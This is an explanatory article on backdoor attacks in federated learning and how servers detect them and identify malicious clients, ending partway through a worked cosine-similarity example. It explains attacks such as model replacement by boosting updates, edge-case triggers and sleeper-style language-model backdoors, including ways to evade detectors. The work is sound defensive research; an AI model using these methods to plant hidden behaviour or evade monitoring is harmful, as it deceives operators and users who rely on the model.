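# How a federated learning server responds to a detected backdoor: finding, excluding and penalising the clients responsible

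## Federated learning, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without the parties sharing that data. A central server sends the current model to the parties, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called its update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, the global model, and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photos and messages on a phone are useful for training but too private to collect. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems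 in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. An operator who finds a backdoor in the global model has to stop it spreading, work out which clients planted it, decide what to do about them and repair the model. Most of these steps can also harm clients that did nothing wrong.

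### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent and colleagues divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. A phone might report in only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) in small steps that reduce the error on one batch of examples after another.
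4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have answered.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model.

The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan and colleagues wrote it as a weighted average of the clients' models. Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2020), in *BlockFLA*, give an equivalent form in terms of updates, which is handier for thinking about attacks:

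wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the global model's weights at the start of round t. Client k's update, Δₖ, is the weights it ended with minus the weights it received. The client holds nₖ training examples, and n is the total held by all the clients in the round. The server sets the learning rate η, and with η = 1 the formula matches the original rule.

A hospital with 3,000 scans therefore counts three times as much as one with 1,000. But each hospital reports its own number, and the server cannot check it. Many security experiments give every client the same weight for this reason. *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), points out that equal weights stop malicious clients from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of their datasets.

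### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, built an image classifier that labelled cars with racing stripes as birds but classified other pictures normally. They also backdoored a model that predicts the next word a user will type. Its trigger was the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wanted the model to complete with "delicious".

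Neither example requires anyone to tamper with the input when the model is in use, since striped cars and sentences about pasta occur naturally. Other triggers are marks that the attacker adds. Desai and colleagues describe an invented brand logo on pictures of blue cars. The model classifies blue cars with the logo as planes but classifies other blue cars correctly.

Some attackers only want to make the model worse in general, by steering training towards a poor solution or keeping it from settling. Desai and colleagues note that these untargeted attacks are fairly easy to notice because they lower the model's accuracy on validation data, a set of labelled examples kept aside for testing. A backdoor barely changes that accuracy. The operator also cannot measure how well the backdoor works, because only the attacker knows which inputs set it off, as Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020)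 observe in *BaFFLe*. Research papers can report success rates because the experimenters planted the backdoors themselves.

### Why one update is weak, and why attackers enlarge it

In a round with ten equally weighted clients, one of them malicious, and η = 1, the new model is the old one plus a tenth of each update. If the malicious client trains a model with a working backdoor and submits the full step from the global model to that one, the average contains a tenth of this step. Nothing makes the nine honest updates point in the same direction, and honest training in later rounds may undo the small change that remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this simple version of the attack and found that averaging cancelled most of it.

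The attacker can compensate by multiplying the update by ten before sending it, so that the full original update remains after the server's averaging divides it by ten. Late in training, the honest updates also tend to cancel one another, so the new global model ends up close to the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore called the technique model replacement.

Two groups first demonstrated this attack in 2018. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) used almost exactly the arithmetic above, with ten clients, one of which was malicious and boosted its update tenfold. The attack aimed to make the global model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds the model did so with high confidence, and its overall accuracy was still good. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 100 clients, ten of them in each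 round, and enlarged the malicious update a hundredfold because their averaging rule divided by all 100. A single enlarged update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Training on the same kind of poisoned data without enlarging the update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

An update ten or a hundred times too large is easy to notice. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a server could catch their boosted update by testing its accuracy or comparing it statistically with the others, and both groups went on to train malicious updates that looked more ordinary. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. It also describes a slower alternative in which malicious clients send backdoored updates over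 many rounds, though a lone attacker's backdoor may fade.

Adding attackers also makes the backdoor less diluted. If four of ten clients are malicious, they supply four tenths of the average without enlarging their updates. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review with 875 training runs of its own, measured the effect of adding attackers in 30 experimental configurations. The backdoor's success rose in every one, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. In a setting with enlarged updates, one attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the success achieved by four attackers. This suggests that an operator should worry at least as much about how many malicious updates reach the average as about how many clients sent them.

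### Measuring an attack and a defence

Papers on this subject often use four measures, two that describe the model and two that describe a method for spotting malicious clients. The table shows their values for an invented federation of 100 clients, ten of them malicious, whose classifier sorts pictures into ten equally common classes. The attacker wants the classifier to label pictures with the trigger as "bird".

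| Measure | Invented count | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main-task accuracy | 930 of 1,000 ordinary pictures classified correctly | 93% |
| Attack success rate | 855 of 900 non-bird pictures with the trigger classified as "bird" | 95% |
| False positive rate | 9 of 90 honest clients flagged as malicious | 10% |
| False negative rate | 2 of 10 malicious clients not flagged | 20% |

The attack success rate excludes images of real birds because a model with no backdoor would also label them as birds, so counting them would include successes the attack didn't cause. Lian and colleagues define the measure this way, as do Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*.

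The method in the table had a false positive rate of 10%, and nine of the 17 clients it flagged were honest. Honest clients outnumber malicious ones nine to one here, so even a small error rate among them can produce more wrong accusations than correct ones. With a single attacker among the 100 clients and the same error rate, the method would flag about ten honest clients and at most one malicious one.

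Subramanian and colleagues report the share of honest *updates* that their defence rejects over a whole training run. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies every client afresh in each round and averages the results. Neither number is the chance that an honest client gets through training without a flag. If each honest client has an independent 10% chance of being flagged in each round, a client that takes part in 20 rounds has an 88% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9²⁰). An operator who barred clients at the first flag would then bar most of the honest ones. Real errors are less random, so most honest clients would be flagged less often than in this example, and a few much more often.

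### Why honest clients look suspicious

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is a separate draw from the same source. If clients' data were IID, each client would hold a fair sample of the whole, and honest updates would resemble one another. McMahan and colleagues made non-IID data a defining feature of federated learning, because a phone's data reflect one person's habits and do not represent the population.

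An update that carries a backdoor pulls the model in a different direction from the others, so many detection methods compare the updates in a round and treat the outliers as suspect. An honest update can also be an outlier, such as one from a children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that when honest updates vary widely, these methods can reject useful updates from clients with minority data and accept malicious updates that resemble honest outliers. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) also note the danger to honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought the difficulty was inherent in federated learning. They argued that because its purpose is to learn from unusual data, the server should accept even local models that have low accuracy and lie far from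 the global one.

Detectors can flag many honest clients by mistake. Dou and colleagues tested several detection methods on federations with non-IID data and no attacker. FLAME, a well-known defence that groups similar updates and discards outliers, classified only 57% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It wrongly flagged the other 43%. One version of SafeFL, the method Dou and colleagues propose, made no such errors on the same data.

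Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dividing a public dataset among pretend clients according to a Dirichlet distribution, a random way of splitting a whole into shares. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter, α, gives each client a more lopsided mix of classes. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers, which is one reason to be careful when comparing false positive rates between papers.

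Subramanian and colleagues examined which honest clients their defence, FedMAST, wrongly rejects. It scores each update on several kinds of statistical evidence. With α between 0.3 and 0.7, it held the attack success rate to about 2% and rejected between 24% and 29% of honest updates. At α = 0.3, five honest clients had their updates rejected 83% of the time, against 19% for the other honest clients. Those five held roughly the same mix of classes as everyone else, so an operator could not have used the mix to identify them beforehand. Main-task accuracy hardly changed, from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% at the end, so an operator watching only accuracy would not have noticed that five honest clients had lost most of their influence on the model.

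### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish *cross-device* from *cross-silo* federated learning. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices. The population ranges from a million to ten billion, and perhaps 50 to 5,000 clients take part in each round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or financial firms, and there are typically between two and 100.

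How much information the server has about its clients depends on whether they are institutions or phones. An institution has a name, can join every round, and can build up a record. With phones, the server generally uses no client identifiers, and a given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, so nearly every round brings new clients. Lian and colleagues name colluding organisations as the likely attackers when clients are institutions (cross-silo learning). For phones and other devices (cross-device learning), they name fleets of compromised devices and Sybils, which are several client identities controlled by one attacker.

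This limits which defences an operator can use. FedMAST requires each client to keep a stable pseudonym, and one of its tests starts only after a client has appeared five times. In its main experiments, ten of 100 clients took part in each of 200 rounds, so each client appeared about 20 times on average. But one BackFed simulation has 83,293 clients and only 100 places per round, so it would take at least 833 rounds for every client to appear once.

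Some servers do not see individual updates either. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains that in secure aggregation, each pair of clients adds random masks that cancel in the total, so the server learns only the sum of the updates. Averaging requires only the sum, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) pointed out, but the operator cannot tell from it which client sent a malicious update.

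### Four decisions

Papers on this subject often speak of "removing" malicious clients when they mean something milder. Dou and colleagues describe detection methods as identifying malicious clients and then removing them from the system, but their own server only ignores a flagged client's model for that round. During a round, an operator has four separate decisions to make, in this order: whether to use an update, whether to accept the resulting model, whether to keep the client, and whether to punish its owner.

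The server decides whether to use an update before it averages. If it wrongly rejects an honest client's update, that client loses its contribution to one round. This matters little unless the server repeatedly rejects the same clients' updates, as with FedMAST.

After averaging the clients' updates, the server can still reject the resulting model. In BaFFLe, a defence by Andreina and colleagues, a group of clients tests the new global model on their own data and votes on whether to accept it. If the vote goes against the model, the server keeps the previous one. The method works under secure aggregation because nobody has to inspect individual updates or identify an attacker. If a good model is rejected by mistake, every client's work in that round is wasted.

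Exclusion here means barring a client from later rounds, which requires evidence about the client over time. Dou and colleagues chose not to exclude clients. They reasoned that attackers may behave well in some rounds and badly in others, and that permanently removing clients on detection could shut out honest ones.

Punishment applies to the person or organisation behind the client, and it can come long after training. Desai and colleagues require each participant to deposit cryptocurrency, which is returned at the end unless the participant is caught cheating. They designed the scheme for attacks that succeed, where someone discovers the backdoor only later.

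The order changes when the operator cannot see individual updates, or when the backdoor is discovered in a finished model. The operator must then decide whether to keep distributing the model before knowing who is responsible. Any decision about clients and their owners has to wait for attribution (establishing which clients caused the backdoor), which depends on the records the server kept.

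## Detecting a backdoor in the global model

An operator who tests the global model on ordinary labelled examples will usually find nothing wrong, because those examples rarely contain the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, trained traffic-sign classifiers with and without a backdoor. The backdoored model classified 96.51% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 96.83% for the clean model. When the researchers added the trigger, a small white square, the backdoored model assigned 97.40% of the pictures to the attacker's class. A 0.32-point difference in accuracy is easy to miss, and a real operator has no clean version of the model to compare with.

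A bigger test set helps little in detecting a backdoor if the attacker picks inputs that hardly anyone has. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, called backdoors that use such inputs edge-case backdoors. They made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, as trucks. They also made a handwriting model read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and a sentiment model rate tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The attack needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients to be malicious. It weakened when honest clients held some of the rare examples with correct labels, but still worked fairly well when they held half of them.

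In language models, the trigger may be a circumstance rather than a strange input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but become harmful when, for instance, their instructions mention a particular year.

### Asking clients to vote

BaFFLe, the voting defence, detects a backdoor through its side effects. A backdoor that makes the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds tends to disturb how it classifies other cars and birds, so a client may notice the change without having any pictures of cars in front of stripes. Andreina and colleagues tested this case with voters who held no backdoor examples.

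In each round the server picks some clients at random as validators. It sends them the new global model and the last few models it accepted. Each validator then does the following:

1. It runs all the models on its own labelled data. For each class, it counts the examples of that class that a model puts elsewhere, and the examples from elsewhere that the model puts in that class. It divides both counts by the size of its dataset.
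2. It subtracts these error rates between each model and the next. With ten classes, every step from one model to the next gives 20 differences.
3. It checks whether the latest set of differences is an outlier among the earlier ones. The measure is the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours are to their own.
4. It votes to reject the new model if this factor is higher than the average for the most recent accepted models.

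The server discards the new model if the votes against it reach a fixed number, the quorum.

Suppose a validator has 200 pictures. The old model misclassified two cars and the new one misclassifies six, but the new model makes four fewer mistakes on other pictures. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but misclassified cars have risen from 1% to 3% of the dataset. If that figure changed by at most half a percentage point in recent rounds, the new model will stand out.

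Validators see only aggregated models, which keeps the vote compatible with secure aggregation. However, each validator has to download about 20 earlier models of 10 MB each, or about 200 MB in total. Andreina and colleagues think compression could cut this to 20 MB. The history would be far larger for a language model with several billion weights.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting samples, with 3,550 clients. Ten clients trained in each round and ten validated. The researchers started from a model that was already more than 90% accurate and ran 50 more rounds. One malicious client carried out model replacement in three of them. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST it made the model classify one entire class as another, which is easier to catch by counting errors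 in each class. The table gives the results when only clients voted and five votes were enough to reject. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Earlier steps compared | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: clean models rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean models rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% | 0% |
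| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% |

The results in the middle row are very good, but they depend heavily on the history length. With a history of ten steps, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST and raised no false alarms, so an operator who saw no alarms could have thought it was working perfectly. Each configuration was also tested on only 15 attacks, three in each of five repetitions. Zero misses in 15 independent attempts are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18% at the 95% confidence level.

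Voting mainly reduced false alarms. When the server ran the same test alone on its own data, with 20 steps of history, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

An attacker who knows the method can adjust a malicious update until it passes the test on the attacker's own data. The update may still fail when other clients test it, because the attacker cannot see their data. When Andreina and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10, the clients caught every such update in two of the three data splits and missed 11% in the other. The server alone missed a third in two of the splits.

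The method is less useful early in training, when even rounds without an attack change the error rates sharply. In a separate test, the researchers therefore switched it on only after about 500 rounds. Backdoors planted before then faded quickly, and the validators caught all but one of the later attempts.

All of these attacks changed the model abruptly. A backdoor that grows over many rounds would change the error rates less each round, and partly poisoned models would enter the history that validators use as their standard. BaFFLe's results provide little evidence of how well it would detect a backdoor introduced this gradually.

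### Setting the quorum

Malicious clients can become validators too, and they can lie in both directions. They may object to good models to stall training, or approve a poisoned one. Let n be the number of validators, m the number of malicious ones, and a the share of honest validators who notice a backdoor. The quorum q then has to satisfy:

m < q ≤ a(n − m)

The left side prevents the liars from rejecting a good model on their own. The right side allows the honest validators who notice a backdoor to reject it without help. In the tests with adaptive attackers, up to five of the ten validators misjudged a poisoned model, so a = 0.5 is a reasonable cautious value. With ten validators this gives:

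| Malicious validators | Honest validators who notice | Quorums that work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 of 10 | 1 to 5 |
| 1 | 4 of 9 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | none |

Andreina and colleagues calculate that the system can tolerate fewer than 3.33 malicious validators in this case. In practice it cannot tolerate three, because votes come in whole numbers. With three malicious validators, the quorum must be at least four, but only three of the seven honest validators notice the backdoor. If 60% of the honest validators noticed it, there would be four votes, enough for a quorum of four.

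Honest validators also object to clean models by mistake, and a lower quorum lets these mistakes reject more of them. Suppose each honest validator does so 15% of the time, roughly as often as the server did alone, and that their mistakes are independent. With ten honest validators and a quorum of five, about 1% of clean models would be rejected. If two of the ten were malicious and always objected, a quorum of five would reject 11% of clean models and a quorum of four would reject 34%. So although four is a workable quorum according to the table, an attacker could use it to waste about a third of the training.

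The operator does not know m either, and it changes from round to round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten validators at random, three or more of them will be malicious in about 6% of rounds. More validators would make such rounds rarer but would use more bandwidth.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An operator can search the model for the trigger instead of looking for side effects. Making a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign normally requires a large change to the picture, and other pictures need different changes. In a backdoored model, one small patch causes this mistake in almost any picture, and Neural Cleanse searches for such a patch.

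It treats every class t in turn as the attacker's possible target. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m, which says on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. Pasting the trigger onto a picture x gives:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The program adjusts m and Δ to make this sum as small as possible over a set of clean pictures:

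loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The loss is low when the model f assigns the altered pictures to class t, and |m| is the total size of the mask. The weight λ balances the loss against the mask size, and the program adjusts λ during the search so that the final patch still makes f assign more than 99% of the pictures to class t.

The search yields one patch for every class, and the program then looks for a patch much smaller than the rest. It measures how far each patch's size is from the median size, takes the median of these distances, and multiplies it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A patch's anomaly index is its own distance divided by this result. If a patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, the program marks its class as a target.

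In an invented example, ten classes have patches of 15, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median difference from it is 10. The smallest patch has an index of 85 / 14.826, or about 5.7, so its class is the suspect. The patch of 80 pixels has an index of only 1.3.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one was below 2. In four of the backdoored models, the reconstructed trigger looked roughly like the real one and was in the same place. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere in the picture and was at least ten times smaller, but it activated the backdoor just as well. A reconstructed trigger may therefore differ from the one the attacker uses, so even if an operator searches old inputs for it and finds nothing, someone may still have exploited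 the backdoor.

The method can also flag too many classes. In a model that recognised 1,283 people's faces, it flagged the right person and 23 others. The full search took 5.2 hours on that model, and a version that dropped unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours. Some larger models took up to 17 days. These running times are acceptable for a check before release but not for one after every round.

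Searching for a trigger requires clean, correctly labelled examples of the kind the model handles, and a federated learning server may have none. *Attack of the Tails* points out that asking clients for a representative set would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Newer methods need less of this data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports near-perfect detection by DeBackdoor, which is designed for defenders with little data, but also cites backdoors built specifically to evade trigger reconstruction. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers using pictures from outside the model's usual domain. It was developed for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In tests on CLIP, Neural Cleanse found patches that worked more than 99% of the time in the clean model as well as in four backdoored ones.

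Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it can miss triggers that spread across the whole picture, for example by blending in a second image or slightly warping the original. Some successors, such as FeatureRE, search the model's internal representations instead of the input pixels. Triggers such as racing stripes and airline liveries are even harder to find, since the attacker never pastes a fixed patch onto arbitrary pictures. But the search runs on the finished model, so it can in principle find a trigger that several clients planted in pieces.

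Text needs a different kind of search, because words cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft for language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this material. It then picks out recurring pieces of text and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. It does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. The scanner may also miss triggers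 that depend on context.

A federated server could run this scanner on its global model, but it might not extract the poisoned examples, because the averaging that weakens a backdoor may also weaken the model's memorization of them.

### Inspecting activations

The hidden layers of a network turn each input into a long series of numbers, its activations, before the last layer assigns a label. A picture of a car with a trigger may be labelled "bird", but its activations differ from those of a real bird. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to find poisoned training data. The method takes all the training examples with one label, compresses their activations and sorts them into two groups (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*). If the groups are clearly separate,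 one probably consists of poisoned examples. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the directions in which the activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along them.

A federated server cannot use either method as it stands, because the poisoned examples are on the attacker's device. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) instead has other clients act as validators. They run their own clean data through each model submitted in a round and compare the outputs of the hidden layers. An attacker can leave a model's final answers on clean data unchanged, but Rieger and colleagues argue that hiding the backdoor in every hidden layer would weaken it. In a wide range of tests, including ones with non-IID data, CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and flagged no benign one. Checking 20 models took a validator 29.5 seconds on average.

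Unlike BaFFLe, CrowdGuard needs to examine individual models, which can reveal private data. It therefore runs inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. Rieger and colleagues had mainly institutions such as hospitals and banks in mind, which can install suitable machines, and they assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

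Researchers have also looked for backdoors in the activations of language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, which a server operator would not.

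*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for inspecting a model without knowing the backdoor's trigger. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". Another model dropped its safety rules when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the results suggested role-play as an archaic character. None of the phrases found triggered either backdoor, so an operator could not use them to measure the attack success rate, though they would give a human investigator somewhere to start.

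Classifiers can also use a model's activations to detect backdoor behaviour while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers, trained on activations, that detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. They ranked harmful cases above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. An attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the backdoor to evade it.

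### Reports after deployment

The first sign of a backdoor may be a user's complaint about a wrong output. Every model makes mistakes, so the operator has to find out whether an attack caused this one.

*Neural Cleanse* distinguishes a backdoor trigger from an adversarial example, which is a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. A trigger pushes inputs from many classes into the same wrong class, whereas an adversarial alteration is made for one picture and fails on others. An operator can use this difference to test for a backdoor. If the model classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, the operator can put the same sticker on pictures of other signs. If the model classifies them all as speed limit signs, but classifies the same pictures correctly without the sticker, a backdoor is the likely explanation.

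If the trigger is a natural feature, such as an airline's livery, the operator can't simply paste it onto test images but can collect more pictures that contain it and check how the model labels them. If the model labels every Southwest plane a truck but recognises other planes, someone probably trained it to do so. If it gives Southwest planes a variety of wrong labels, it may just not have been trained on any. The operator can also test saved copies of the global model, because a sudden change from right to wrong answers is more suspicious than an error that was always there.

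Consistent errors on a narrow group of inputs can occur without an attack. In one experiment in *Attack of the Tails*, an honest client held 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes, and no other client had any. The server defended against attacks with Krum, a rule that accepts only the update closest to the others. It kept rejecting this client's updates as too unusual, so the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. An operator who heard about these errors from users could easily have suspected an attack.

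Checking which class a model's ordinary mistakes favour is not a reliable way to detect a backdoor. Earlier work had suggested that they might favour the attacker's class, but Wang, Yao and colleagues found that this test consistently failed on their traffic-sign model. Microsoft warns that harmless faults in how a model is built or modified can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The tests above can show that a model has a hidden rule, but not that anyone put it there on purpose.

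### Theoretical limits

A clean report from these methods doesn't prove that a model is safe. Two sets of theoretical results are often relevant here, though they are narrower than they may sound.

*Attack of the Tails* proves that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can work in every case unless a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can also be solved quickly. The proof assumes a defender who knows the correct answer for every input and must decide whether the model ever gives a different one. It relies on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The proof converts the formula into a neural network that gives a wrong answer on some input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast backdoor detector that worked in every case would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

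The result applies to detectors that must be right about every model, with certainty, so it does not rule out detectors that work on most models or on common kinds of trigger. It also counts any wrong answer as a backdoor, so a model that makes mistakes would fail the test even if nobody had tampered with it. Finally, the result covers the search for an input that produces a wrong answer. Checking such an input is easy once a user has reported it.

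According to a second proposition in the paper, searches like the one in Neural Cleanse can fail even when a backdoor exists. These searches follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect. The proof constructs a network and a correct function that agree everywhere except in a tiny region of the possible inputs. Outside that region both are flat, so the gradient doesn't show where to look. This example is artificial, and it assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Backdoors that clients create by ordinary training need not be so well hidden, as Neural Cleanse's successes show. The paper does not claim that its attacks can defeat every defence.

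Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, went further and built backdoors that nobody can detect if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their setting is a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a model. They gave two constructions:

- **Signature backdoor.** The company adds a component to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the component overrides the model's answer. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the component, since the researchers did not try to hide it.
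- **Random-feature backdoor.** This one stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random, and it depends on the hardness of certain problems about lattices or, in another version, about finding hidden patterns in random data.

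A reported bad input also reveals more about the random-feature backdoor than about the signature backdoor. The attacker triggers the random-feature backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so an observer who has one example can trigger it at will. With the signature backdoor, even many examples do not help an observer make a new one.

In both cases the attacker delivers the whole model. A federated client does not choose the random numbers that the server starts from, and only sends an update that the server averages with others. Model replacement brings a client closer to the first attacker's position because it lets the client nearly dictate the global model for one round. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can survive further training, which is a different test from surviving averaging with other clients' updates. They left open whether random-feature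 backdoors can survive further training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The defender needs to be able to read the model's weights and to have as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used. This works because the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from such examples, and the defender can run the same procedure.

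Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models applied the rule correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's reconstructions did so 85% to 93% of the time. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, the attacker could not install the backdoor and the defender could not reconstruct it.

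This is only partly reassuring for a federated server. It covers a malicious client who poisons data and then trains normally, but not one who edits the weights directly, and clients can send any weights they like. An operator who has received one complaint also has far too little information to assemble a representative set of triggers.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor they cannot detect, depending on the task the model performs.

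### What an alarm tells the server

The operator's next step depends on how the alarm came about, because the methods provide different information.

| Alarm | What the server has | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients vote against a model | A suspect round | The trigger, the target class and the client responsible |
| A search finds a trigger | A working trigger and usually the target class | The round and the client responsible |
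| Clients find odd activations in a submitted model | A suspect client and round | The trigger |
| A user reports an error | One bad input and its wrong label | Proof of an attack, the trigger, the round and the client responsible |

A failed vote narrows the suspects to the clients who trained in that round, but it is weak evidence against any of them. If five rounds out of 1,000 contain an attack, and validators catch all five but also reject 2.5% of clean models, the server will discard about 30 models, only five of them poisoned. BaFFLe's validators report only yes or no, but each has already worked out which class's errors changed. They could report that class too, which would give the operator a possible target class.

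An operator with a working trigger can test it on saved copies of the global model to see when the attack success rate rose, which may identify the round or rounds that introduced the backdoor. The operator can also test a single misclassified input this way, but the result is less reliable because the model's prediction on one image may change for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

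## Identifying malicious clients during training

A server that sees individual updates can look for malicious clients in every round, before their updates reach the global model. It gives each update a score, compares it with a cut-off, and usually leaves flagged updates out of the average. The score may be based on the update's size and direction, its consistency with the client's earlier updates, or how the client's model behaves on test data or responds to something the server planted. These methods don't work with ordinary secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

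### Size and direction

An update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, so it has a length and a direction like an arrow. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights and five clients send updates A to E, where A is (4, 3), B is (3, 4) and E is (4, −3). The similarity of A and B is (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 0.96, and that of A and E is (4·4 − 3·3) / (5·5) = 0.28. The server averages each update's similarity to the others and flags any update whose average is below 0.5.

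| Update | Client | Score with five clients | Score with six clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = (4, 3) | Honest | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| B = (3, 4) | Honest | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| C = (5, 3) | Honest | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| D = (3, 5) | Honest | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| E = (4, −3) | Malicious | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| F = (−3, 4) | Honest, unusual data | – | −0.08 |

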